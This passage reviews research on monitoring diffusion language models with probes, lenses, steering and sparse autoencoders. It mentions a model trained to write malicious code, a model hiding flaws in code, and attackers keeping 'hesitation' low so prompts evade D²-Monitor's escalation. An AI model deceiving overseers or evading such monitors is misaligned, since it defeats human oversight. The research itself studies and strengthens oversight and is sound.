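Tsatsos made that comparison, and the result depended heavily on the test set. The probes were trained on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share the same alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process and how to kill a person. On types of prompt excluded from training, the probes reached AUCs of 0.878 to 0.931, against 0.728 for the best text-only classifier. On prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, the probes reached 0.669 to 0.840, against 0.640 for the text-only classifier.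 The probe's advantage there was only 0.03 for one of the four models.

The test is also limited because its labels describe the texts rather than the model's behaviour, which can change when the model is converted. DiffusionGemma gets more AIME problems wrong than Gemma 4, so a probe that predicts whether an answer will be correct would have to track different successes and failures in each model. Testing probes on the 56 concepts doesn't show whether a transferred probe would do that.

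Reading the last token also makes the test easier than monitoring a canvas. At that position, both kinds of attention cover the whole text, so the two modes differ only in what the earlier tokens' vectors contain. At position 5 of a canvas, bidirectional attention includes 251 tokens that causal attention would leave out. A partly denoised canvas also contains random tokens, and the model adds the self-conditioning state to its embeddings. The Alignment Forum researchers addressed part of this problem by testing bidirectional attention, but on the benchmark's texts, not on partly denoised canvases. Their probe experiment didn't address the other three problems.

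### Probes that survive retraining

Probes can also still work after heavy retraining when the model stays autoregressive, which makes the result for DiffusionGemma less surprising. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to distilled versions, which DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning each base model on 800,000 samples prepared with its reasoning model R1. Tsatsos also measured how far distillation had rotated the safety direction, which runs from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one.

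| Base model | AUC on the base model | AUC of the same probe on the successor | AUC of a new probe on the successor | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |

The old probes lost almost nothing, and fitting new ones would have gained at most 0.033. If the safe and unsafe prompts formed two equal round clouds, and only rotation by an angle θ hurt the probe, it would keep a share cos θ of the separation between the classes, or 82% to 86% here. It kept 88% to 98%. Movement at right angles to a probe's weights doesn't change its output, and some of the rotation was probably in such directions. This could also explain why Gemma 4's probes still worked despite the drop in overlap.

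A probe's false alarm rate can rise even when its AUC stays stable. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. Thresholds also carried over badly between datasets. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic ones in OR-Bench. An overseer who moves a probe from Gemma 4 to DiffusionGemma should therefore recalibrate the threshold, using the probe's scores on DiffusionGemma for the kind of text it will monitor.

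Tsatsos tested distilled models, not diffusion models. The distilled models kept causal attention and next-token prediction, whereas DiffusionGemma's training changed both for denoising. The similar outcome therefore doesn't prove that the mechanism is the same.

### Models that share no weights

LLaDA has no autoregressive ancestor, so there is no earlier model whose coordinates it shares. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, get around such differences by describing each example through its angles to a fixed set of reference texts, which they call anchors. If h(x) is a model's activation for an example x, and h(aᵢ) is its activation for anchor i, then the i-th number in the new description is

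rᵢ(x) = arccos( h(x) · h(aᵢ) / (‖h(x)‖ ‖h(aᵢ)‖) )

Rotating all of a model's activations leaves these angles unchanged, so a probe that reads the angles would still work after the 90-degree rotation that makes an ordinary probe fail. With 300 anchors, every model yields 300 numbers per example, whatever its size. The researchers also join the activations from all layers into one long vector before computing the angles, so they don't have to match layers between models. Adding a new model requires running it once on the anchors, without any labels.

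Several of their tasks concern the model's own behaviour, unlike the 56 concepts. In one, the probe predicts which answer the model will choose in a multiple-choice quiz. In another, it predicts whether a separate safety classifier will label the model's response unsafe. In a third, it predicts from the first 128 tokens of a maths solution whether the finished solution will be correct.

They report how much of the probe's advantage over guessing survives the move:

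share kept = (AUC after transfer − 0.5) / (AUC on the same model − 0.5)

For the maths task, the AUC was 0.780 after transfer and 0.818 on the same model, so transfer kept 88% of the AUC above the chance level of 0.5 (0.280 / 0.318).

| Property predicted | Average share kept |
|---|---|
| The model's choice of answer | 99.1% |
| The correct answer | 90.7% |
| Whether a response is unsafe | 85.0% |
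| Whether a maths solution will be correct | 88.1% |

These averages use the source probe that transferred best among the other models, which can be identified without any labels from the target. The transfer depended on anchors. Ordinary probes moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B did no better than chance, even though the two models have the same width and depth.

Some transfers failed even though the target model contained the information. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models into repeating common falsehoods, probes from all the other models were near chance on Llama-3.2-3B, while a probe trained on that model worked well. On the maths task, transferred probes had an AUC of about 0.52 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, compared with about 0.79 for probes trained on it. GPT-OSS was the only mixture-of-experts model among the new models in that test. Bakker and Louizos think its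 routing between experts may have contributed, but they can't separate this from other differences. DiffusionGemma is also a mixture-of-experts model, so the same problem could affect probes moved to it from an unrelated model.

An overseer therefore can't conclude that a behaviour is absent because a transferred probe doesn't fire. To check, they would need at least some labelled examples from the new model, so transfer would save less work.

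Bakker and Louizos tested only autoregressive models. Trying anchors on LLaDA would require choosing which denoising step to read and whether the anchors should be finished or partly masked texts. A half-masked draft may lie at a large angle to every finished anchor because of its masks alone.

### Turning activations into words

A probe can detect only properties that someone has thought to label. A lens translates an activation into a list of words, so an overseer can examine what the model represents without deciding in advance what to look for.

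Liang and Pan did this with the logit lens when they decoded CODI's vectors. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a refinement, the Jacobian lens, which first estimates what the remaining layers usually do to the activation. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here, each entry gives how much one number in a final-layer vector changes when one number in the middle-layer vector changes slightly. The researchers average these tables over positions and a thousand prompts:

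J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over positions t, positions t′ ≥ t, and prompts

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position t, norm is the model's usual rescaling, and W_U is the matrix that turns final vectors into a score for each token. The activation tends to make the highest-scoring tokens more likely, now or later in the text.

Suppose a middle layer represents Mars as (1, 0), the later layers usually turn this into (0, 1), and W_U scores "Mars" by the second coordinate. The logit lens gives "Mars" a score of 0 because it skips the later layers. Ignoring the rescaling, the Jacobian lens gives it 1. If the later layers changed nothing on average, J_ℓ would be the identity matrix and the two lenses would agree.

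Gurnee and colleagues found much the same in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For a question whose answer was "red", the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successively higher layers. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but produced only meaningless fragments in roughly the lower 58% of the network.

### What the averaging leaves out

Averaging separates a general tendency to bring up a word from its use in one particular prompt, but it can also hide things. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the averaged matrix amplifies a direction v of unit length by

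‖J v‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

where a(v) is the average size of its effect on the final layer. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. The first, ρ_τ, is high if the effect stays the same at different distances along the text, and the second, ρ_c, is high if it stays the same from one context to another. A direction that pushes the output one way in half of all contexts and equally hard the opposite way in the other half gets a ρ_c of 0. It drops out of the lens even though it affects every output.

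Thus, if a word doesn't appear in the lens output, that is weak evidence that the model isn't using the concept. In a diffusion language model, the same averaging could hide a direction whose effect reverses between early and late denoising steps. The basic lens also has no entry for concepts that take more than one token to write.

### The lens on DiffusionGemma

The Alignment Forum researchers fitted three Jacobian lenses on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. One was for Gemma 4, one for DiffusionGemma with causal attention, and one for DiffusionGemma with bidirectional attention. The causal lenses average an activation's effects on its own position and later ones, as in the formula. With bidirectional attention, an activation can also influence earlier positions, so the third lens averages over the whole canvas. The researchers then used each lens on both models.

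Their test problems, designed by Gurnee and colleagues, require the model to work out a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The score is the share of all layer-position pairs at which this word is among the lens's top 20. A random token from the 262,000-token vocabulary would be in the top 20 less than 0.01% of the time.

A lens can work well and still score far below 1. Barez and colleagues note that in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens is most informative between about 38% and 92% of the network's depth. At earlier layers it returns noise, and at the last layers it mostly returns the upcoming output. Gurnee and colleagues scored the problems more generously, by reading one chosen position and counting a success if the word appeared at any layer, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

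The lenses largely transferred. In a poetry problem, they showed the rhyme word in both models a full line before it was due. This is better evidence than the clickbait probe in one respect, because the rhyme word isn't in the prompt. Counting the prompt's words couldn't reveal it, so the lens must be picking up something the model has computed.

These are still harmless problems with a known intermediate step. Gurnee and colleagues also looked for signs of bad intentions in Anthropic's models. When they applied the lens to a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick". Applying the lens to a version of DiffusionGemma with similar training would test much more directly whether it helps to monitor the model.

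### Concepts that appear before their cause

With bidirectional attention, a concept can show up in the lens at a position before the word that triggers it. The Alignment Forum researchers found that, in some problems, a position before the operand (the item the model has to transform) encoded that operand. This can't happen in an autoregressive model unless it has predicted what comes later.

A warning sign could appear at many positions on the canvas, which makes it easier for an overseer to catch. But its source is harder to find, because a suspicious word at position 20 could come from position 200.

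### Trouble with the logit lens, and tools that write sentences

Engels and colleagues report much less success with the logit lens, which they struggled to get working on DiffusionGemma's intermediate layers between denoising steps. They list the reason as an open question. Their truncation results don't depend on the logit lens, because they come from the model's final predictions at each step.

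The coordinates may change too much between the middle layers and the last one, a problem the Jacobian lens corrects. But Gurnee and colleagues found the logit lens quite useful on Claude, where it captured much of the same content as the Jacobian lens, so DiffusionGemma may pose an additional difficulty, possibly because of the random tokens on a half-finished canvas. Finding out would require a comparison of the two lenses on the same drafts, which the Alignment Forum researchers didn't publish.

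Engels and colleagues suggest trying the tuned lens, which learns a separate map for each layer to predict the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues' results make this less promising for finding hidden steps. In their tests, the tuned lens tended to show the answer rather than the steps before it, and on the poetry problems it recovered almost none of the rhyme words. It might still help an overseer see how soon an answer settles.

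Other tools describe an activation in sentences, which could express relationships that a list of single words leaves out. In June 2026, Engels and colleagues suggested two of these, natural language autoencoders and activation oracles, for cases where simpler lenses fail. They also asked whether such an autoencoder could describe a whole canvas at once. The later Alignment Forum experiments covered probes, steering and the Jacobian lens, but neither of these tools. A third option is a patchscope, which inserts an activation into another run of the model and has the model describe it. Engels and colleagues think this might suit DiffusionGemma particularly well because it is already trained to take vectors as input.

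## What can probes trained on a diffusion model detect, and when during denoising?

Probes trained directly on a diffusion language model can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones and can predict, imperfectly, whether an answer will be correct. The main studies so far don't test whether these probes can detect misbehaviour by the model itself. Unlike the probes carried over from Gemma 4, they don't require a diffusion model that was adapted from an autoregressive one, so they work on LLaDA as well as on Dream.

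The model recomputes its activations at every denoising step, so a probe's designer must choose a step, or combine several, as well as choose a layer and a position. The vector at position 20 may represent a guess about an empty slot early in the run and a word in a finished sentence later. A probe that combines steps may learn how far denoising has progressed instead of the property of interest. The probes in *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) predict this progress.

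### Will the answer be right?

Chiu and Liu (2026), in *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models*, trained linear probes to predict whether a finished output would pass an objective check. LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B each worked through four tasks, with 128 denoising steps per response:

- In the JSON task, the output had to parse and match a reference structure.
- In grade-school maths, the final number had to be right.
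- In Python programming, the function had to pass its tests.
- In multiple-choice science, the model had to choose the right letter.

The models succeeded on 41% to 78% of the examples, depending on the task, so the probes could be trained on many examples of both success and failure.

The researchers recorded every layer's activations at seven steps between the first and the last. They divided the response into four equal stretches and averaged the vectors within each. Each vector has about 4,000 numbers, so a probe has many ways to fit a few hundred examples by chance. To reduce this risk, the researchers used principal component analysis to find the 64 directions along which the vectors vary most, then fitted a logistic regression to the vectors' coordinates along those directions.

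Chiu and Liu count 33 layers in LLaDA, so with seven steps and four stretches there are 924 possible probes per task. The best of so many will beat chance by luck. To measure this, they shuffled the labels so there was nothing real to learn, then again picked the best layer and stretch. The AUC was 0.53 to 0.58, compared with 0.65 to 0.88 for most of the real probes. In another check, they chose the layer and stretch without looking at the test examples, which lowered the AUC by only 0.01 on average.

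| Task | LLaDA, first step | LLaDA, best step | Dream, first step | Dream, best step | Qwen2.5, prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Maths | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Python | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Science | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

The last column suggests that the early signal has little to do with diffusion and that the first-step probes mainly detect how hard the question is. The column shows results for a probe on the autoregressive Qwen2.5, which predicted from the prompt alone whether the diffusion model would succeed. This probe did about as well as the first-step probes on every task except JSON, where it was slightly worse.

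In a further test that supports this, the researchers started five runs with different random seeds for each JSON prompt, had the probe pick the most promising one near the start, and finished only that run. The share of correct outputs didn't improve. The probe could distinguish hard prompts from easy ones, but not correct runs from incorrect runs on the same prompt. A probe for cheating would have to distinguish between runs on the same prompt.

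During denoising, the AUC rose by 0.08 to 0.11 on maths, Python and science, and by less on JSON. Dream's AUC on science stayed flat until the last step, then jumped from 0.61 to 0.71. Chiu and Liu describe this increase as unique to diffusion models, but their autoregressive probe had no access to any of the answer. Bakker and Louizos's probes, which used the first 128 tokens of an autoregressive model's maths solution, reached an AUC of about 0.82. Activations probably become more informative in both kinds of model once part of the answer exists.

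### Length and other shortcuts

A probe might predict correctness from the length of the output. Chiu and Liu found that probes could separate long outputs from short ones with AUCs of 0.78 to 0.99, usually higher than those of the correctness probes. They then retrained the correctness probes on correct and incorrect outputs with matching lengths. The AUC fell most for Dream on JSON, from 0.84 to 0.75, and didn't fall at all on Python. Length therefore explains some of the signal but not most of it.

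They also trained a classifier on surface features of the finished text, such as its length, its format markers and the letter chosen in the science task. The activation probes beat this classifier in seven of eight cases, and their AUC was 0.12 higher on average across all eight. The exception was Dream on science, where the text classifier did slightly better. The probes also beat classifiers based on the model's uncertainty about its tokens.

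These comparisons rule out crude shortcuts, but an overseer would probably have a better text monitor, such as a language model that could read the same drafts and check the arithmetic or trace through the code. Until someone compares the probes with a monitor like that, we can't tell whether the activations add anything to a careful reading of the text.

The most informative layers differed between the two models. In LLaDA they were usually layers 22 to 28. In Dream they were mostly layers 15 to 25, close to the best layers in Qwen2.5, from which Dream was adapted. But on JSON, Dream's best layer dropped to between 4 and 7 from step 32 onwards. This is similar to Kong and colleagues' finding that some of Dream's computation moved to early layers, but it could partly be noise. The JSON task had only 272 examples, and the scores of Dream's JSON probes fell the most, by up to 0.07, when the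 researchers chose the layer without using the test examples.

In a simulation, Chiu and Liu used the probes to abandon runs with a predicted failure probability of at least 80%. The predictions were right for 73.5% of LLaDA's JSON outputs, compared with 51.5% for always guessing the more common result. On science they were right 79.6% of the time, barely better than the 78.2% from the same guessing method. Probes this inaccurate might save some computing time, but using them to block outputs would also discard many good ones.

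### When can a probe read the words?

*Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* (Lu, 2026) examined individual words rather than the correctness of a whole response. Lu took short passages from Wikipedia, masked 40% of the tokens, and had the base version of LLaDA-8B fill them in over 32 steps. Linear probes used the final layer's vectors at the masked positions to predict the original token's part of speech, its rough semantic class (such as name, number or function word) and the exact token.

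| Property | Accuracy at the first step | Accuracy at the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 57.9% | 60.2% |
| Semantic class | 59.8% | 62.3% |
| Exact token | 13.4% | 15.5% |

Lu's figures show that coarse properties are easier to read from the model's activations than exact words. They do not show Lu's conclusion that coarse properties appear earlier, since all three accuracies were close to their final values at the first step.

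The low accuracy for exact tokens is due more to the probe than to the model. A third of the test tokens never occurred in the probe's training data, and on the rest its accuracy was 23.4%. The model's output layer predicts tokens far more accurately from the same vectors. When its prediction for a position never changed after the first step, that prediction was correct about 62% of the time. An overseer who wants to know which word is coming would do better to use the model's predictions than to train a probe.

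The curves may also be flat because 60% of each passage was visible from the start. *Rate-Resolved Text Evaluation with Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested LLaDA on translations with 10%, 50% or 90% of the tokens masked. Surface properties of a masked word were much easier to decode when little of the text was masked. In ordinary use, LLaDA starts with a fully masked response, so the information about each word may increase more during denoising than it did in Lu's runs.

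Lu also tested how much later words depend on earlier ones by re-masking a fifth of the filled-in words partway through a run. Re-masking at step 2 lowered final accuracy by about 3 percentage points, with almost all of the loss at other positions. The loss peaked at 11 points around the middle of the run, but by then nearly all of it was at the re-masked positions. So the first few words filled in have an outsized influence on the rest, which is a reason to monitor the early steps even if probes are more accurate later.

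The model's confidence is a poor predictor of correctness at late steps. Correct tokens ended with an average confidence of 0.88, and incorrect ones with 0.82. In the run that Lu examined in detail, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.03 to 0.42. A monitor's fixed confidence threshold would therefore correspond to a different level of accuracy at each step.

### Following a false answer through the run

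Hallucinations are false statements that a model presents as fact. *TDGNet* (Hemmat, Torr and colleagues, 2026) argues that a detector should track hallucinations through the whole denoising run, because a diffusion model may drift into a false answer or correct a false one before it finishes. In a masked model, these changes happen in the predictions for positions that are still blank.

Their detector is a small neural network that reads both the activations and the attention weights, which measure how much each token draws on every other. It works in four stages:

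1. At four points in the run, it builds a graph with one node for each token. It links two tokens if one attends strongly to the other in the last layer.
2. Each node starts with a compressed version of the token's activation and collects information from its neighbours.
3. A memory for each token combines this information with what the detector stored at the previous point.
4. The detector weights the four points by how informative they are, averages over the tokens, and outputs the probability of a hallucination.

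On four question sets, the average AUC was 0.68 for LLaDA and 0.73 for Dream. The best alternative for LLaDA was semantic entropy, at 0.65. This method has the model answer five times and measures how much the answers differ in meaning, so it took nearly five times as long. For Dream, the best alternative measured how similar the wording of repeated answers was, and scored 0.69.

Following the whole run helped only slightly. Hemmat and colleagues also built graph detectors that read LLaDA at a single step. These scored between 0.61 and 0.66, and the best, which read the step halfway through, was only about 0.02 below the full detector. The gain was similar when the detectors had to find individual false tokens. The full version had AUCs of 0.87 and 0.85 on two datasets, compared with 0.84 and 0.83 for the single-step version.

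Removing the links between tokens had a much larger effect, lowering the AUC to between 0.40 and 0.49. Hemmat and colleagues conclude that isolated activations aren't enough to detect hallucinations. But an AUC of 0.40 is worse than guessing, and Chiu and Liu's probes predicted errors without any attention graph. The low AUC may be due more to how the reduced detector was built than to what the activations contain.

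The detector also transferred poorly between subjects, with AUCs of 0.49 to 0.62 when it was trained on one set of questions and tested on another. An overseer would therefore need labelled examples for each kind of question. *DynHD* (2026), a later detector, is also based on the assumption that the cues are spread over the run, and looks for deviations in how denoising unfolds.

Even a perfect hallucination detector wouldn't necessarily detect lies, because these labels record whether an answer is false, and a model can give a false answer by mistake.

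### Hesitation as a warning sign

*D²-Monitor*, by Liu and colleagues, checks the denoising run for signs that a simple probe is about to make a mistake, rather than for a pattern that indicates harm. When it finds such signs, it passes the case to a larger probe.

The simple probe is linear. It reads the activations averaged over all positions and gives each step s a score d_s, which is positive for harmful and negative for harmless. A step is hesitant if its score is within a chosen margin τ of zero, where the probe's verdict changes:

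n = number of steps with |d_s| < τ

Suppose five steps score 2.1, 0.3, −0.2, 0.4 and 1.8, and the margin is 0.5. The middle three steps are hesitant, so n is 3. If n is no higher than a second threshold, λ, the simple probe decides by majority vote. Here it would classify the prompt as harmful, because four of the five scores are positive. If n is higher than λ, the larger probe decides instead, using every step from the first hesitant one to the last. With λ set to 1, it would use steps 2 to 4. It would still use step 3 if step 3 had scored −0.9, because steps 2 and 4 are hesitant.

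The number of hesitant steps predicts the simple probe's errors well. Liu and colleagues measured performance with macro-F1. For each class, F1 combines precision P (the share of the probe's verdicts for that class that are right) with recall R (the share of the class that it finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes, given here out of 100. The simple probe scored 10 to 14 points lower on runs with at least one hesitant step than on runs with none. The gap between runs with the fewest and the most hesitant steps was about 30 points.

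Adversarial prompts, written to get past safety filters, cause more hesitation. They made up about 47% of the test prompts in WildGuardMix, the main dataset, but 81% of those the monitor escalated for the instruction-tuned LLaDA-8B.

The researchers train the larger probe only on stretches where a simple probe is uncertain. A probe would look too confident on examples it had already seen, so they find these stretches by scoring each part of the training data with a simple probe trained on the other parts. In the version called D²-MLP, the larger probe is a network with one hidden layer of 256 units and about a million parameters. The published averages imply that it handles roughly a quarter of the WildGuardMix prompts for the instruction-tuned LLaDA-8B.

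### One step, all steps or the difficult ones

The table compares three monitors on WildGuardMix.

| Model | Linear probe, last step | Linear probe, average of all steps | D²-MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B Base | 83.7 | 85.3 | 88.2 |
| LLaDA-8B Instruct | 86.6 | 87.6 | 89.5 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.9 | 87.4 | 89.4 |
| LLaDA-2.0-mini | 76.1 | 79.4 | 83.4 |

Averaging the activations over all steps raised the score on three models but slightly lowered it on LLaDA-1.5. The differences are modest. Averaging corrected about 16 of the 1,725 test verdicts on LLaDA-8B Instruct and made about nine incorrect on LLaDA-1.5.

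Averaging across steps may help only by reducing noise, since a prompt is equally harmful at every step. The improvement therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the steps contain different information about harm.

D²-MLP outperformed both linear probes on every model, but it also uses a more powerful classifier. Liu and colleagues separated the effects of its components on LLaDA-8B Instruct. The larger probe scored 87.8 when trained on all runs and applied to every prompt. Training it only on hesitant stretches raised the score to 89.3, and applying it only to escalated prompts raised the score further to 89.5. On this dataset, most of the gain came from focusing training on difficult cases. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, escalation contributed more.

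Which steps the larger probe reads seems to matter little. In a single run on ToxicChat, D²-MLP scored 90.5 when it read the hesitant stretch and 90.3 when it averaged over all denoising steps. Together with the small gain in *TDGNet*, this suggests that an overseer can start with a simple average over steps and add complexity only if it improves detection of the target property.

Applying these methods to DiffusionGemma would take some adaptation. LLaDA runs for a preset number of steps, so the midpoint is known during the run. DiffusionGemma stops once its text has settled, so the midpoint is known only after the run ends. Longer runs would also tend to have more hesitant steps, so a monitor might need to use the share of hesitant steps instead of the count.

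### Harmful prompts are not harmful behaviour

Liu and colleagues label each example according to its prompt. A request for help with a violent crime counts as harmful even if LLaDA refuses it. A request for a sorting function counts as harmless even if the model hides a flaw in the code. High scores therefore show that the monitor can detect dangerous requests, but they don't show whether it can detect misconduct by the model.

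A monitor that reads only the prompt can perform about as well as *D²-Monitor* on WildGuardMix. Llama-Guard-3-1B, a small language model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe, scored 89.9 after being fine-tuned on the same training data. On this dataset, the advantage of *D²-Monitor* is that it needs less computation, since it has less than a two-thousandth as many parameters and reads activations that the diffusion model computes anyway.

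The text monitor outperformed *D²-Monitor* when tested on different datasets from the one used for training. After training on WildGuardMix, it scored 80.4 on ToxicChat, compared with 71.6 to 75.3 for the versions of *D²-Monitor*. On prompts from an OpenAI moderation dataset, it scored 74.5, compared with 66.8 to 70.5. These tests somewhat favoured *D²-Monitor*, because the researchers chose its thresholds using labelled examples from the new dataset.

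Simpler probes did even worse than *D²-Monitor* on the new data, so an overseer shouldn't rely on activations alone to catch unfamiliar kinds of harmful request. Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker could also get around the escalation rule by writing prompts that keep hesitation low, so that the prompts never reach the larger probe.

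## Do interventions show that the model uses what is read from its activations?

A property can be easy to read from a model's activations without affecting what the model writes. In CODI's two-step problems, for example, Liang and Pan could still decode the intermediate value at late vectors, but copying the correct value into those vectors never corrected the answer. Nothing in particular causes a network to erase information after using it.

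Researchers test what the model uses by changing its activations and observing the output. Steering adds a direction, ablation removes one, and patching copies in activations from another run.

A toy model shows why successful steering doesn't prove that a model normally relies on a direction. Suppose its activations consist of three numbers, h₁, h₂ and h₃. It answers in French if h₂ + h₃ is above zero and in English otherwise. On ordinary prompts, h₁ and h₂ are both 1 for French prompts and both −1 for English ones, while h₃ is always 0.

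| Number | Can a probe read the prompt's language from it? | Effect of adding 2 on an English prompt | Effect of setting it to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | Yes | None | None |
| h₂ | Yes | The answer switches to French | French prompts get English answers |
| h₃ | No | The answer switches to French | None |

The model uses only h₂, and showing this requires both a probe and an ablation. A probe on h₁ is perfectly accurate even though the model doesn't use h₁. Steering with h₃ also works, but h₃ plays no part in how the model handles ordinary prompts.

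Ablation can also mislead. If the network holds a second copy of the information, removing the first changes nothing, and removing too much can make the model's writing worse overall. A fair test also removes random directions for comparison and checks that the model can still do unrelated tasks.

Models differ in which activations they use, even on the same task. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes and then patching to look for where autoregressive models plan the rhyme of a couplet. Patching at the line break between the two lines was effective in Gemma-3-27B. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, which kept using the last word of the first line.

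### Steering DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4's directions

The Alignment Forum researchers tested whether directions fitted in Gemma 4 also steer DiffusionGemma. They took 11 concepts, including happiness, from *Representation Engineering*, which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. For each concept, they averaged the last-token activations over one set of texts and over a contrasting set, then used the difference as the direction:

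v = average activation on positive texts − average activation on negative texts

For each concept, they fitted a separate direction v in Gemma 4 and in each of DiffusionGemma's two attention modes. A model then continued a neutral prompt twice, once with v added at layers 9 to 19 and once with it subtracted. A judge saw the two texts in random order and had to pick the one written with v added. Random guessing would be right half the time.

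The researchers conclude that steering largely transfers, but they report the accuracies only in a chart. In one example, they apply a happiness direction from Gemma 4 to both models on the same prompt.

The forced choice keeps general disruption from counting as success, because disruption unrelated to happiness would leave the judge guessing. But it measures the strength of the effect poorly, because a slight difference in tone is enough for the judge to pick the right text every time. The judge also doesn't rate how well either text reads.

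The successful transfer of Gemma 4's probes showed that DiffusionGemma still represents many concepts along the same directions as Gemma 4. The steering result shows that its later layers also still respond to such directions in much the same way. But the researchers don't report removing any of these directions, so each could still be like h₃ in the toy model.

At least some of the runs added the direction over the last 80% of the prompt. DiffusionGemma's canvas can attend to the prompt but doesn't rewrite it, so those runs tested how the model reacts to an altered prompt. They don't show whether the same direction would steer a half-finished draft.

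### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a long list that it has learned:

x ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b

Here x is the activation, each v is a feature's direction, each f is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Nearly all the f values are zero for any activation. Ideally, each feature stands for one thing a person can name, which would give an overseer something more specific to monitor or change than a direction fitted to a pair of text collections.

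In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders, each with about 16,000 features, on the diffusion models Dream and LLaDA and, for comparison, on the autoregressive models Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. They covered six layers of each model. For the diffusion models, they trained separate autoencoders for masked and visible positions.

A language model described each feature and then predicted, from the description alone, which new texts would activate it. For a feature about the Internet of Things, 13 of 14 predictions were right. For a feature described as responding to the letter "e", the language model predicted that all 14 texts would activate it, but only four did. Readers can therefore misinterpret a list of active features if the descriptions are inaccurate.

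The researchers also replaced the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model became at predicting hidden tokens. Autoregressive models usually get worse, since the reconstruction is imperfect. The diffusion models Dream and LLaDA sometimes got slightly better when this was done in an early layer, especially if the autoencoder could use only a few features. Perhaps the reconstruction leaves out noise from having so much of the text masked, but Wang and colleagues don't test an explanation. In these cases the model didn't need what the autoencoder discarded to predict typical text, though the discarded part could still have included a rare but important signal, because the loss is an average.

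### Do features steer diffusion models better?

To steer Dream, Wang and colleagues added one feature's direction at every position and at each of 30 denoising steps. They scored the result as

S = C + 0.3 P

where C is how much more strongly the text expresses the concept, and P is the relative fall in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. A negative P means the text became less fluent. The table compares Qwen2.5 with whichever of Dream's two autoencoders had the higher S at each layer.

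| Layer | Qwen2.5, concept gain C | Dream, concept gain C | Qwen2.5, overall S | Dream, overall S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 14 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 23 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 27 | 0.03 | 0.33 | −0.02 | 0.38 |

Dream scored higher overall than Qwen2.5 at five of the six layers, but up to layer 14 the features changed Dream's text no more than they changed Qwen2.5's. Dream's advantage at layers 1, 5 and 10 came from fluency. Wang and colleagues say diffusion models typically score 2 to 10 times higher in deep layers, but Dream's score at layer 23 was 1.6 times higher.

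The large gain at layer 27 is hard to interpret because that layer is close to the output. Adding a direction there may do little more than raise the scores of certain words. In one example from the paper, adding a feature for mathematical bounds filled a neutral sentence with mentions of lower bounds and upper limits. This shows that the feature affects vocabulary, but an overseer who wants to know why a model made a decision would need evidence from earlier layers.

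The features also changed differently depending on the order in which Dream filled in its tokens. On grade-school maths, Dream solved 8% of the problems when it filled positions at random, and 56% or 59% when it filled its most certain positions first, depending on how certainty was measured. With random order, the active features changed little from step to step. With the other two orders, they changed more at first while a position was masked, then settled, and the deep-layer features kept changing even after the position's token was fixed. Wang and colleagues suggest that these patterns could help in designing better orders. They compared only three orders and did not intervene on the features, so we can't tell whether the changes contributed to the accuracy.

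A monitor built on features might also keep working after further training. Autoencoders trained on Dream's base version worked almost as well in the instruction-tuned version as autoencoders trained on that version directly, except at layer 27, where they raised the loss much more. A monitor would therefore most need retraining at layer 27, which is also where steering was strongest.

### A good probe can be a bad steering direction

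*Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) tests several ways of making diffusion models write with a given sentiment, topic or style. The table gives classifiers' confidence, in per cent, that the text had the intended attribute, averaged over the three attributes.

| Model | No steering | Probe weights | Difference of averages | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 35.1 | 44.9 | 52.8 | 95.0 |
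| Dream | 30.8 | 90.0 | 95.5 | 99.5 |

Probe weights steered Dream well but had little effect on LLaDA. Autoencoder features changed LLaDA's text strongly, so the weak probe result doesn't mean that LLaDA doesn't use these attributes. The autoencoder features also lowered fluency from 3.56 to 2.56 on a five-point scale.

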